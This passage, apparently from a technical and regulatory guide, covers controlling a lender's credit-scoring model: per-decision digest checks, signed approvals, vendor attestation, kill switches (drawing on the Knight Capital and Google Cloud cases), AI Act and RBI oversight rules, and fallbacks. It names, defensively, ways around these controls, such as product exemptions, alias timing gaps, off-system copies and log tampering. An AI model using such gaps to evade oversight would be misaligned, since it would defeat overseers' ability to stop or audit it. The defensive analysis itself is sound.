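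The files can also change after the check if another program on the server can write to them. In KServe, the download step does not run again when only the model program restarts. Recalculating the digest at intervals would shorten the time an altered file could go unnoticed. A release can also miss one server, as happened at the American trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, so each server has to run the check itself.

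### The check before each decision

The earlier checks establish which files are on a server. They can't establish whether a particular loan is within the approved scope, and they don't react if the approval ends while the model is running. For that, the system has to check each application:

```
function decide(application):
    running  = digest of the manifest for files and settings in use
    approval = signed approval for that digest, if one exists

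    if approval is missing or its signature is invalid:
        outcome = fallback(application, "version not approved")
    else if approval is revoked or today is outside its dates:
        outcome = fallback(application, "approval not in force")
    else if application is outside the scope of approval:
        outcome = fallback(application, "outside approved scope")
    else:
        outcome = score_and_apply_rules(application)

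    write_record(application, running, approval, outcome)
    return outcome
```

The value of "running" must come from the files and settings themselves. If the server just reads "version 3.2" from a line in its configuration, the check will pass no matter what the server has loaded. Staff can edit settings while the model is working, so the server should recompute the settings' digest for each application. A processor that hashes 200 megabytes a second can do this for a 10-kilobyte settings file in a twentieth of a millisecond.

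Suppose the lender has four servers. Three run version 3.2, but the latest release missed part of the fourth, which still has the model file from version 3.1 alongside the new feature code. Nobody has approved that combination. Three applications arrive:

| Application | Version check | Scope check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 euros, reaches server 1 | d61e...: approved and in date | Within scope | Version 3.2 decides |
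| 15,000 euros, reaches server 2 | d61e...: approved and in date | Above 10,000 euros | An employee decides |
| 6,000 euros, reaches server 4 | 8a40...: no approval | Not reached | Server 4 passes it to server 1 |

In the second case, the marketing department raises the maximum on the web form. Applications for larger loans go into a queue, and if 5% of applicants ask for more than 10,000 euros, the queue grows by 25 an hour. Somebody will notice on the first day, and the lender will have to deal with it, because 600 applications a day at 20 minutes each would occupy 25 employees full time.

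In the third case, the applicant may never know anything was wrong, because another server has the approved version. Without the check, server 4 would decide 125 applications an hour, for an average of about 1,500 before a nightly comparison found the mismatch.

Software can only enforce limits that it can check against data in the application. A limit on the loan amount is easy to check. But if the committee excludes self-employed applicants, the form has to ask about employment, and applicants have to answer truthfully. The check also can't detect how people use a score later. Marketing staff might use stored scores to choose whom to offer a credit card. The committee never approved that use, but the software wouldn't block it because the check only runs on applications.

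The record written at the end is the lender's main evidence of which version decided a case. Chandrasekaran would include the policy version as well as the model version, so that reviewers can replay old decisions and compare policies. If the record includes the manifest digest, an auditor can retrieve the exact files used, run the stored application through them and check whether the result is the same. Changing the cut-off changes the digest, so the change also appears in the log. At 2 kilobytes per record, keeping every record for the CBUAE's five-year minimum would take about 44 gigabytes.

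Staff who can edit the log could still alter past records. A common defence is to include in each record a digest of the previous one, so that altering an entry breaks the match with the next. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the lender should also periodically send the latest digest to an outside auditor.

### Approvals in a form that software can read

Committees usually write their conditions in prose, and somebody has to turn them into fields that software can compare. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format that the American standards agency NIST developed for security controls. The paper adds 16 properties, including the measure to compute, the threshold and its justification, and whether a failure should only be logged, trigger a warning or block the process.

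A test of this approach used a credit model built from a public German dataset of 1,000 applicants. The software ran three checks on the data before training and two on the model afterwards. Four of the five passed, but the data failed the check for equal treatment by age, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. In blocking mode, this failure would have halted the training.

The gender check on the data passed narrowly, at 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80, but the paper also reports a ratio of 0.787 between the positive rates of men and women, which would have failed. A computer can verify a pass in this format, but a person still has to find out what the software measured. Cilla Ugarte works for the company behind the software. The test ended before deployment and did not cover the live system.

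Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for an AI company, propose a component that would evaluate live requests in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. They have AI agents in mind, not credit scores. The component would check who is asking for what action, on which resource and in what circumstances, then return a decision together with obligations, such as getting a person's approval or writing an audit record. Obligations would suit a lender because many approvals have conditions attached. For example, a committee might let version 3.3 score small loans provided that an employee reviews one in ten. Software that returns only yes or no cannot express that condition.

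Lenders can already buy or download registries, signing tools and deployment gates. The case for checking every live credit decision rests more on reasoning than on trials, but the reasoning is fairly simple. If a server compares file digests before making a decision, it will not use files that fail the comparison.

### When a vendor runs the model

If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the lender has no files to compute a digest from. The simplest substitute is a pinned version name, where the lender asks for one exact version in every request and the vendor promises not to change what the name refers to. Leaving the name out is risky. In Google's registry, for instance, a request without a version gets whichever version is the default, according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*.

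A lender that pins a model by name relies on the vendor's promise not to change it, but the lender can test that promise by having the vendor rescore the same stored applications every night and comparing the results. If a change alters 1% of scores, a test of 200 randomly chosen applications has a 13% chance of missing it, and a test of 500 has less than a 1% chance. This method works for a model that always gives the same score for the same input. A language model may word its answer differently each time even if nobody has changed it, so an exact comparison is useless.

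*Hardware attestation* gives stronger evidence. The vendor runs the model in a protected part of a processor. The hardware computes digests of the program and the model, puts them in a statement, and signs it with a key that the vendor cannot extract. The lender verifies the signature and compares the digests with those of the version it validated, without seeing the model's weights. *KNOX* (2026), a system for generative models, produces a signed statement for each model call. It also signs digests of the rules in force together with the inputs from which it derived them, so that nobody can substitute more permissive rules later. A credit vendor could bind a score to an approved scope in the same way. The lender still has to trust the hardware's maker, and the statement covers only what runs inside the protected part. If the vendor computes the features elsewhere, the attestation would still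 verify despite an error like Equifax's.

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the hardware. The vendor first publishes a commitment to the model, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each score, the vendor sends a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. The lender can check the proof but can't work out the weights from it. But producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the score.

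How much proving time matters depends on the model. A formula like version 3.2 with 30 features needs about 30 multiplications per score, while a language model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 7 billion for each fragment of a word. Proof times measured on language models are therefore a poor guide for a scorecard, and the lender should ask the vendor to time proofs for the model it is buying. At 500 applications an hour, a machine that produces one proof at a time has 7.2 seconds for each.

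### What a matching digest cannot show

These checks all compare the running system with the approved one, and they do not examine incoming data. If Equifax had tied its feature code to a signed approval, its servers would not have run the altered code unless somebody had approved it. But a lender that bought the faulty features would still have found every digest correct, because the features reached it as input data.

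Aliases cause trouble when the check and the download happen at different times. For example, the gate looks up "champion", finds version 3.2 and allows the deployment. A minute later, someone moves the alias to version 3.3. The server then starts, downloads "champion" and gets a version that nobody has approved. Kliukovkin warns about this interval. An alias can also move unintentionally, because deleting the default version in Google's registry automatically passes the alias to the next most recent one. The remedy is to look up the alias once, record the version's digest and use only the digest from then on.

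There are also ways around the check, some of them built into the products. The approval status in SageMaker does not apply to models registered outside a model group. Google's gate always admits images on its exemption list, and operators can override it in an emergency, though the override is logged. Outside these products, an analyst may run a file of applications through a copy of the model on a laptop. The lender can limit the damage by putting a final check where decisions take effect, so that the payment system releases no money and the letter system sends no refusal without a record of a valid approval. A model that bypasses the earlier checks can then still compute scores, but they cannot trigger a payment or a refusal.

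A stronger objection is that the check also blocks repairs. Suppose the bureau changes a code overnight and version 3.2 starts to misread it. An engineer has a one-line correction ready in ten minutes, but the correction creates a new version without an approval, so the servers reject it. The flawed version still passes the check because its approval is valid. The lender can use its fallback until someone with authority signs the correction, or it can allow an emergency override. An override that anyone could use at any time would defeat the purpose of the check, so it needs a short time limit, a named user and a review the next day.

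The check can also fail. If the approval service works 99.9% of the time, it will be down for almost nine hours a year. If the lender's system fails closed, about 4,400 applications will go to the fallback during that time. Kliukovkin accepts a similar drawback, conceding that strict checking would let an attacker who controls the storage prevent servers from starting. A lender can reduce its exposure by saving a copy of the approval on each server, but a server may then act on an approval that somebody has just revoked.

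No engineering can make this check catch a bad model that has been correctly signed. A signature shows who vouched for a file, and Liu and Tsai point out that someone who has tampered with a model can sign it just as validly as an honest builder. At a lender, a bad model is more likely to be signed because the committee was careless. Every server will then run the flawed version and record the results. Staff who see the check pass 12,000 times a day may even take this as a sign that the model is sound. If an employee notices at noon that refusals have doubled since the morning, every digest will still be correct, and the check will not stop the model.

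## The case for a named person who can stop the model

When an employee at a lender sees at noon that loan refusals have doubled, the cause may be bad data from the credit bureau, a faulty release, or an advertisement that attracted many applicants who can't afford the loan. Finding out which could take the rest of the day. People who give priority to a human stop want a named person to be able to halt the model on suspicion, without waiting for the answer or asking anyone's permission.

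Their argument depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the lender normally refuses 30% of applicants and is now refusing 60%, which means 150 extra refusals an hour. Suppose also that a delayed answer costs the lender 5 euros in staff time and goodwill, and a wrong refusal costs it 100 euros in lost business. Stopping the model delays 500 applicants an hour, at a cost of 2,500 euros. Leaving it on costs 15,000 euros an hour if it is faulty, and nothing if it is sound. If *p* is the probability that the model is faulty, stopping is cheaper when:

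*p* × 15,000 > 2,500, or *p* > 1/6

On these invented figures, the lender should stop the model even though it is probably sound. Counting the harm to applicants would lower the threshold for stopping further, while a poor fallback would raise it. The lender can stop the model without knowing which explanation is right. A repair requires that knowledge, and people who attempt one on a running system may guess wrong.

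### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out what went wrong there in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for it in SMARS, the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The new code was to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg to turn on the new code. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers over several days and missed one of the eight.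 Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the technician's work.

Power Peg had another defect. It used to count the shares traded for each customer's order and stop when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything turned it on after that, it would keep sending orders without end.

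The first signs came before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders activated the old code. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

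Senior staff saw a large position building in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If those positions grew at an even pace, they passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them from memory, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

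Knight relied mainly on its technicians, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a reasonable step for anyone who suspected the new release. But those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause.

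Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or over 10 million for each minute of trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. If the losses had accumulated at an even pace, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about 51 million dollars. This is a rough estimate because the failed repair changed the pace and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight disposed of the shares.

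The SEC concluded that Knight Capital's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. This supports giving a named person the authority to stop a system, but it doesn't prove that doing so would have saved the firm. The SEC didn't report that anyone wanted to disconnect the order router but lacked permission.

Engineers can also cite the Knight case in favor of automatic limits. An automatic limit would have acted within seconds, before any manager could have stopped the system. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a set level. Where a system can lose 10 million dollars a minute, automatic limits have to come first. A lender has more time, and nobody has thought to set limits for many of the faults that could occur in its system.

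### What market rules require

The SEC brought its case against Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price, size or duplication suggests an error. They must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

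The provisions described in the SEC's order against Knight Capital concern keeping bad orders out of the market, and none mentions a kill switch. The SEC addressed the need to stop a system under the general duty to manage the risks of market access. It found that Knight had no procedures for halting its router when the router behaved abnormally. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to consider the SEC's allegations carefully, including the one about controls to halt a system.

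European law is more explicit. Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues where they trade. They must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, because otherwise they couldn't cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Knight's staff had a similar problem because the account they were watching held positions from several sources, and they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The regulation also requires that compliance staff always have access to the kill function or direct contact with the people who do.

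A stop can also cover decisions that haven't yet taken full effect. If the example lender pays out loans every evening, a stop at 3 p.m. could hold that day's payments while staff recheck the loans. The lender would still have to honour any agreement it had signed, but if national law allows, it could correct an offer the applicant had not yet accepted.

### Stopping a credit model under the AI Act

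The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Its duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Version 3.2 is such a simple formula that lawyers could dispute whether it counts as AI under the Act, but the example lender assumes that it does.

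Article 14 requires *providers*, the organisations that develop such systems or have them developed, to design them for human oversight. Its aim, as quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override a result. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act applies these requirements "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how elaborate the stop has to be.

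A factory machine is in a safe state when it stands still, but a credit system can continue to do harm after its model is stopped. Suppose the lender's website waits ten seconds for a score and refuses the application if none arrives. If the model were stopped, the website would refuse 500 people an hour, including every applicant who deserved a loan. For the example lender, a safe state means that the stop causes no automatic refusals, no application is lost, and any application in progress starts again under the fallback.

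Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer, so this duty applies to it. Kandikatla and Radeljić interpret authority as the independence to question and challenge the system's output. An overseer who understands the model but has to persuade the head of lending before stopping it would lack that independence.

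A deployer must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must inform the provider or distributor, and the authority responsible for enforcing the Act, without undue delay. "Reason to consider" is a low threshold, and the lender need not have found the cause. But the duty covers only those kinds of risk. A model that wrongly refuses older applicants clearly raises a question of fundamental rights. If a model merely prices every loan slightly too low, the loss is the lender's own, and the duty to suspend probably doesn't apply.

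A named person can have the authority to stop the model without having to approve every decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić distinguish three arrangements. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in decisions as they happen. A human *on the loop* monitors a system that works independently and intervenes when necessary. A human *in command* has ultimate authority over the system. At 20 minutes per application, reviewing all 12,000 a day would occupy 500 employees full time. The person with authority to stop the model is therefore on the loop for individual decisions and in command for halting the model.

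### What India's central bank asks for

The Reserve Bank of India uses the same three terms in paragraph 60 of its June 2026 draft, where it asks for a kill switch. It also asks that people periodically review the model's outputs and decisions for anomalies. In the next paragraphs, it says that overseers need enough expertise to "challenge, override, or escalate" problems. Including "escalate" weakens the requirement, since a firm could meet it with an employee who may only report a problem to someone else.

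Paragraph 60 of the draft applies only to AI models. For models in general, firms are expected to plan for disruption and failure and to be able to recover from a change that goes wrong, but not to have a kill switch. A firm could therefore use a traditional scorecard to decide as many applications as a machine learning model would, without being expected to have a way to stop it.

The final guidance of December 2026 keeps the substance, including the kill switch. According to EconoTimes, people should be able to intervene in AI systems and override, suspend or deactivate them. Mint adds that firms should guard against employees blindly following AI decisions. Kumari lists human oversight and verification of outputs among additional requirements for models that generate content or act on their own.

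The central bank has refused to set uniform standards for kill switches or human oversight, according to Mint. Each firm therefore decides who holds the switch, how quickly it must work and whether anyone has to test it. A firm could meet the expectation on paper with a procedure that takes a day to stop the model.

### How many decisions a slow stop exposes

The cost of delay is easy to calculate. Suppose a fault begins at one moment and the model stops at a later one, and applications arrive at a steady rate in between. The number of decisions made under the fault is the rate multiplied by the time that has passed. That time has three parts, because somebody has to notice the problem, somebody has to decide to stop, and the stop has to reach every server:

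exposed decisions = hourly rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

If the example lender takes 6 hours to notice a fault, 1.5 hours to decide and 6 minutes to stop the model, the model makes 500 × (6 + 1.5 + 0.1) = 3,800 decisions while the fault lasts. Not all of them will be wrong. If the fault affects one applicant in five, it affects 760 people.

Changing one part at a time shows where the lender can gain most:

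| Case | Exposed decisions |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3,800 |
| Staff notice after 3 hours instead of 6 | 2,300 |
| The stop authority decides in 15 minutes instead of 90 | 3,175 |
| The switch takes 1 minute instead of 6 | 3,758 |
| No switch, and a new software release takes 4 hours | 5,750 |
| The decision waits 15 hours for a meeting the next morning | 10,550 |

Of the 3,800 decisions, 3,000 are made before anyone notices the fault, so a lender that already has a working switch should probably spend any additional money on detection. A faster button would prevent only 42 of them. Authority matters most in the last row, where the lender has seen the problem and has the means to stop it, but nobody on duty is entitled to act. Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that committees with shared accountability tend to stall when speed matters most,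 and that authority must exist before an incident. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, and they offer no measurements of such delays.

### How long Google's red button took

Six minutes is an assumption, and a real emergency switch can take much longer. On 12 June 2025, an outage hit Google Cloud, which many companies use to run their software. It began in Service Control, the part that checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies. Google had added a feature to Service Control on 29 May. The feature came with a "red button" that could turn off that part of the policy checks, according to the copy of Google's report published by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer.

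Google had released the new code one region at a time, but none of those releases tested the part that later failed, because only a certain kind of policy change would activate it. Such a change was added to the policy data at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, according to the report quoted by Willison (2025). Google copies this data around the world almost instantly. The change contained blank fields, which made Service Control crash and restart repeatedly in every region, according to the technical site BestHub.

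Google's engineers began working on the problem within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Although the switch already existed, half an hour passed between finding the cause and finishing the stop. If the example lender's switch took half an hour instead of 6 minutes, the lender's total would rise from 3,800 decisions to 4,000.

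The lender can't count on Google's speed in the earlier steps, even if a further 200 decisions seem tolerable. Engineers see the errors from a crash at once, but a model working from wrong data gives answers that look ordinary. Google also has engineers on duty who specialise in such failures.

BTW Media blames part of the delay on Google having to deliver the switch through the same environment that was failing. The outage also affected the service that decides what logged-in users and programs may do, according to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company. If a lender's stop button requires its ordinary login, the fault the lender wants to stop could lock it out.

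An instant switch could halt every model by mistake. The faulty policy data did so much damage because it reached every region within seconds, and a mistaken stop signal could spread as fast. The lender can reduce this risk by keeping the signal very simple and testing what the servers do when it arrives damaged or incomplete.

### A stop control for version 3.2

Since neither the AI Act nor the Indian guidance specifies the control in detail, the example lender has to write its own rules. They might look like this:

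| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Holder | The credit risk manager on duty |
| Deputies | Two named managers, each entitled to act alone |
| Grounds | Reasonable suspicion of serious harm; no diagnosis needed |
| What the holder can stop | Version 3.2, one product, one country, or all automated credit decisions |
| Access | A separate login, plus a telephone route to the operations staff |
| Restart | Two people, one of them from outside the lending department |
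| Record | Who stopped what, when and why, and when each server stopped |
| Drills | Every three months, including one at night each year |
| Protection | No penalty for a stop made in good faith |

The lender decides applications around the clock, but a manager who works 40 hours a week covers only 24% of those hours. The authority to stop the model therefore has to belong to a role that passes from shift to shift, with a list that shows who holds it at any moment. Deputies cover the times when that person is asleep or on a train. If each of three people answers within five minutes 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, the chance that none of them answers in that time is one in a thousand. A telephone network failure would make all three unreachable at once, which is one reason to have someone on site who can also stop the model.

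The pay of the person who can stop the model should not depend on how many loans the lender grants. This rules out the head of personal lending, who owns version 3.2 of the model and loses sales whenever it stops. Like any other employee, the head of lending can still ask for a stop.

#### Choosing how much to stop

A narrow stop affects fewer applicants, but the holder needs some idea of where the fault is. If refusals have doubled in only one country, stopping the model there may be enough. If nobody knows where the fault is, the holder should stop the model more widely and then restart the parts that staff have shown to be sound. The holder can also see from the inventory entry that loan pricing depends on version 3.2 and may have to stop with it.

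The lender can build the stop into the check that already runs before each decision. Every server keeps a small file, the stop flag, which lists what the holder has stopped. Two lines at the start of the check are enough to use it:

```
if the stop flag covers this application or is over 60 seconds old:
    return fallback(application, "model stopped")
```

If the servers fetch the flag every 10 seconds, a stop reaches all of them within 10 seconds, during which the lender makes one or two decisions. Most of the six minutes in the example is then spent logging in, choosing what to stop and confirming the result. The 60-second rule covers a server that can't receive the signal because it has lost its connection. Under the same rule, a failure of the service that supplies the flag will stop every model, so the lender should run that service in two separate places.

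The person who holds the switch should have a screen that shows when each server stopped. Knight Capital's trouble began with one server out of eight, and if the screen showed only "stop sent", a lender might not notice that one server was still running the model.

If the flag service or the login fails, the holder needs another way to stop the model. The holder could phone operations staff, give a password, and have them cut the connection between the website and the scoring servers. This cruder method stops everything, and it works only if the website then sends applications to the fallback instead of refusing them.

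A supplier's model needs similar preparation. Duffus and May point out that the supplier often holds the power to take such a system offline, and that a named owner at the bank has no real authority unless the contract grants it. This is most serious when the supplier deals with customers directly, such as by contacting them about overdue debts. If the supplier only sends scores, the lender can stop requesting or using them, whatever the contract allows. The lender should still have a contractual right to prompt notice of incidents, because otherwise it may not know to stop.

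#### Restarting the model

One person should be able to stop the model, but two should have to agree to restart it. A mistaken stop delays applicants until someone reverses it, while a mistaken restart exposes them to the fault again. The people who want to restart the model will be under pressure from a growing queue, and they may have convinced themselves that they know what went wrong, as Knight's technicians may have done. The second person's job is to ask what evidence supports their explanation.

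The restart should be gradual. BestHub reports that when Google's servers restarted together, they overloaded a database, and that large regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The lender could send a tenth of applications to version 3.2 for the first hour. If the fault is still there, it will affect 50 decisions instead of 500. If version 3.2 itself proves defective, the approver should revoke its approval, and no pair of employees should be able to turn it back on.

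#### Records and drills

The record should include the time when the fault began, as far as staff can establish it, and the times when someone noticed it, decided to stop the model and saw the last server stop. The lender can then put its own figures into the formula. The lender should also record false alarms and times when the holder considered stopping the model but decided not to. The Reserve Bank of India asks in its draft for periodic reviews of interventions, overrides, incidents and near misses.

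Such a review has to look beyond the fault that caused the incident. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. According to the SEC, Knight fixed the controls on that system but did not check whether other systems could send erroneous orders. A lender that stopped version 3.2 because of a bad bureau file should likewise ask what would happen if the income data were wrong.

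Switches can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender releases new software 25 times a year, and each release has a 2% chance of breaking the switch. After a year without a test, the chance that it still works is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. With a test every three months, the chance just before each test is about 88%. Automatic tests after every release would be better still, but they wouldn't show whether the person on duty can find the login at 3 a.m. A five-minute live drill affects about 42 applications, and the fallback can handle them.

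#### Protecting the person who stops it

The arithmetic at the start of this section implies that many justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. When the chance of a fault is just above one in six, almost five out of six stops will interrupt a sound model. If a lender punishes these stops as errors, its managers will learn to wait for proof, and the model will make more decisions that may be faulty while they wait.

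The rules should therefore protect a stop made in good faith, even if it cost the lender money. A review should judge the holder on what they could have known at the time. The rules shouldn't protect someone who stops the model to settle a dispute with a colleague. A long run of false alarms may mean that the holder needs better information or training.

A named person can also become a scapegoat. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures of an AI system whose workings they couldn't see. The same could happen to a duty manager who had no alert, no useful screen and ten minutes to decide. The lender should record what information the holder had, and the people who chose that information should be responsible for its gaps.

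Even if the holder is protected from blame, they still have to deal with 500 people an hour applying for loans. Duffus and May argue that a kill switch exists only in theory if managers won't disable a failing system because doing so would also stop essential work.

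## The case for planning what replaces a stopped model

Halting credit decisions can harm applicants. Someone whose car has broken down, for example, may need a loan this week to keep getting to work. People who prioritize the fallback want the lender to choose and test a replacement in advance, because the replacement determines how disruptive a stop would be and therefore how readily anyone would order the stop.

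The invented example used to justify stopping on suspicion also shows how much the replacement matters. In it, a faulty version 3.2 costs the lender 15,000 euros an hour, a wrong refusal costs 100 euros, and a short delay costs 5 euros. The lender normally accepts 350 of its 500 applicants an hour.

| What follows the stop | Hourly cost of stopping | Stopping is cheaper if the chance of a fault is above |
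|---|---|---|
| The website refuses everyone | 350 × 100 = 35,000 euros | No level, even certainty |
| Applications wait in a queue | 500 × 5 = 2,500 euros | 1 in 6 |
| Version 2.9 decides, and wrongly refuses 2% more applicants than a sound version 3.2 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 euros | 1 in 15 |

With version 2.9 ready to take over, a manager can stop the current model on a much weaker suspicion. If the website would refuse everyone once the model stopped, the manager would do better to leave it running, even knowing it was faulty.

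### Five fallbacks compared

The lender has five main options. The capacities below come from the running example, and the other entries are judgements a real lender would have to test.

| Fallback | Capacity | Errors | Fairness | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version (2.9) | All 12,000 a day | Slightly more than a sound version 3.2; possibly the same fault | Known from its validation, unless applicants have changed | Weeks, while its approval lasts |
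| Simple scorecard | All 12,000 a day, for small loans only | More, because it uses less information | Favours people the lender already knows | Days or a few weeks |
| Human review | 1,000 a day | Staff catch odd cases but differ from one another | Staff can consider circumstances, but may be prejudiced | Indefinitely, at that volume |
| Queue | Accepts everyone, decides nothing | No wrong decisions, but some people give up | Hardest on people who need money soon | A day or two |
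| Closing to new applications | None | None | Hardest on people with few other lenders | Hours or days, before the lost business becomes serious |

A simple scorecard adds up points for a few facts, such as years as a customer, missed payments on the lender's own accounts and the share of income that goes on debt. It doesn't use credit bureau data, so errors in that data can't affect it. But someone who has just moved from another bank gets no points for ten years of prompt repayment there. European law still requires the lender to check income and expenses properly, which is a good reason to use the scorecard only for small loans.

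If the lender can't decide applications at all, closing the web form is kinder than taking applications and refusing them. People then know at once to try elsewhere, and no one receives a refusal that has nothing to do with their finances.

### Forty underwriters and 12,000 applications

The example lender employs 40 underwriters, the staff who assess loan applications by hand. Each underwriter can decide 25 applications a day, at about 19 minutes per application, so together they can decide 1,000. If the lender stops the model and sends every application to them, the queue grows by 11,000 a day.

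The wait grows with the queue. If the underwriters take applications in order of arrival, someone who applies one day after the stop has 11,000 people ahead of them and waits 11 days. After two days, the wait for a new applicant is 22 days, and it passes 30 days before the end of the third. Overtime hardly helps, since the queue would still grow by 10,500 a day even if output rose by 50%. The lender would need 480 underwriters to keep up, and no lender would keep an extra 440 on staff for a rare emergency.

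*Triage* means sorting applications so that only some of them need a person. The lender could let the simple scorecard approve loans of up to 3,000 euros to customers with good records, and let fixed rules refuse people whose repayments would clearly exceed what they can afford. If this settles 8,400 cases a day, 3,600 remain for the underwriters. The daily growth of the queue is then:

growth = applications × share that need a person − cases that staff can decide

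| Share that need a person | Cases for staff each day | Daily growth of the queue | Length of stop before a new case faces a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12,000 | 11,000 | 2.7 days |
| 30% | 3,600 | 2,600 | 11.5 days |
| 15% | 1,800 | 800 | 37.5 days |
| 8% | 960 | 0 | No limit |

The lender can therefore use its staff numbers to work out how many applications the scorecard and the rules must settle. Forty underwriters can keep up only if at least 11 of every 12 are settled without them. But extending the scorecard means using it on more cases that it judges poorly. If the lender halves the underwriters' share from 30% to 15% by leaving 1,800 borderline cases a day to the scorecard, and the scorecard gets one in ten wrong, the lender makes 180 errors a day to avoid adding 1,800 people a day to the queue. It may prefer the queue if the stop lasts two days, but probably not if it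 lasts two weeks.

The backlog also affects the restart. After a one-day stop, 11,000 people are waiting. If the scoring system handles 1,000 applications an hour and 500 new ones arrive each hour, clearing the backlog takes 22 hours. The lender should fetch fresh bureau data for everyone in the backlog, since some will have borrowed elsewhere in the meantime.

### Partial measures

The lender can often limit the harm without stopping the model completely. If the model may be granting loans to people who can't repay, cutting the maximum loan from 10,000 euros to 3,000 limits the loss on each loan. This doesn't help people whom the model wrongly refuses.

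If the model is wrongly refusing applicants, the lender can let it continue to approve loans while underwriters review every refusal. The model normally refuses 30% of applicants, so the underwriters would receive 3,600 cases a day. If a fault has doubled the refusals, they would receive 7,200 a day and the queue would grow by 6,200 a day. The workload is therefore heaviest when the fault is worst. The lender could limit the reviews to applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, but a fault such as a misread bureau code may push good applicants far below it.

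The lender can also hold payments until the next morning while the model keeps deciding, which gives staff time to check a sample.

An overly broad response to suspected fraud can harm customers, as happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. According to CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), an automated system flagged suspicious deposits for the bank's employees to review. From at least 2011 to October 2016, when the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the customer's whole account and any other accounts they held. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average, and the bank is paying them over 160 million dollars. It later began to hold only the suspect deposit when that was enough to prevent further fraud, and the order required it to use such lesser restraints where reasonable. CFPB called the filter faulty, but a narrower hold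 would have reduced the harm from its mistakes even if the filter had stayed the same.

### Why an earlier version can fail

Conditions have changed since the lender last used version 2.9, and returning to it can fail for several reasons, even though its past use makes it look like the safest choice.

The format of the data may have changed. Suppose the bureau used to report the months since a missed payment as a number, and now writes "36+" for anything over three years. Version 3.2's data preparation can read that, but version 2.9's can read only numbers and enters zero instead, so a missed payment from four years ago looks as if it happened this month.

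An older version may need data that is no longer collected. If version 3.2 doesn't use length of employment, the web team has probably removed the question from the form, so version 2.9 would have no value for that field. The systems that receive the score may have changed too. A score of 620 might mean a 4% chance of default in version 3.2 and 6% in version 2.9, so a pricing model built for the new scale would set interest rates too low if it received version 2.9's scores.

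The approval of version 2.9 may have lapsed when version 3.2 replaced it. If so, servers that check approvals will not run version 2.9. The lender should approve the earlier version for use in reserve, perhaps for up to 14 days at a time, and have the validator repeat the tests that changes in the data could affect.

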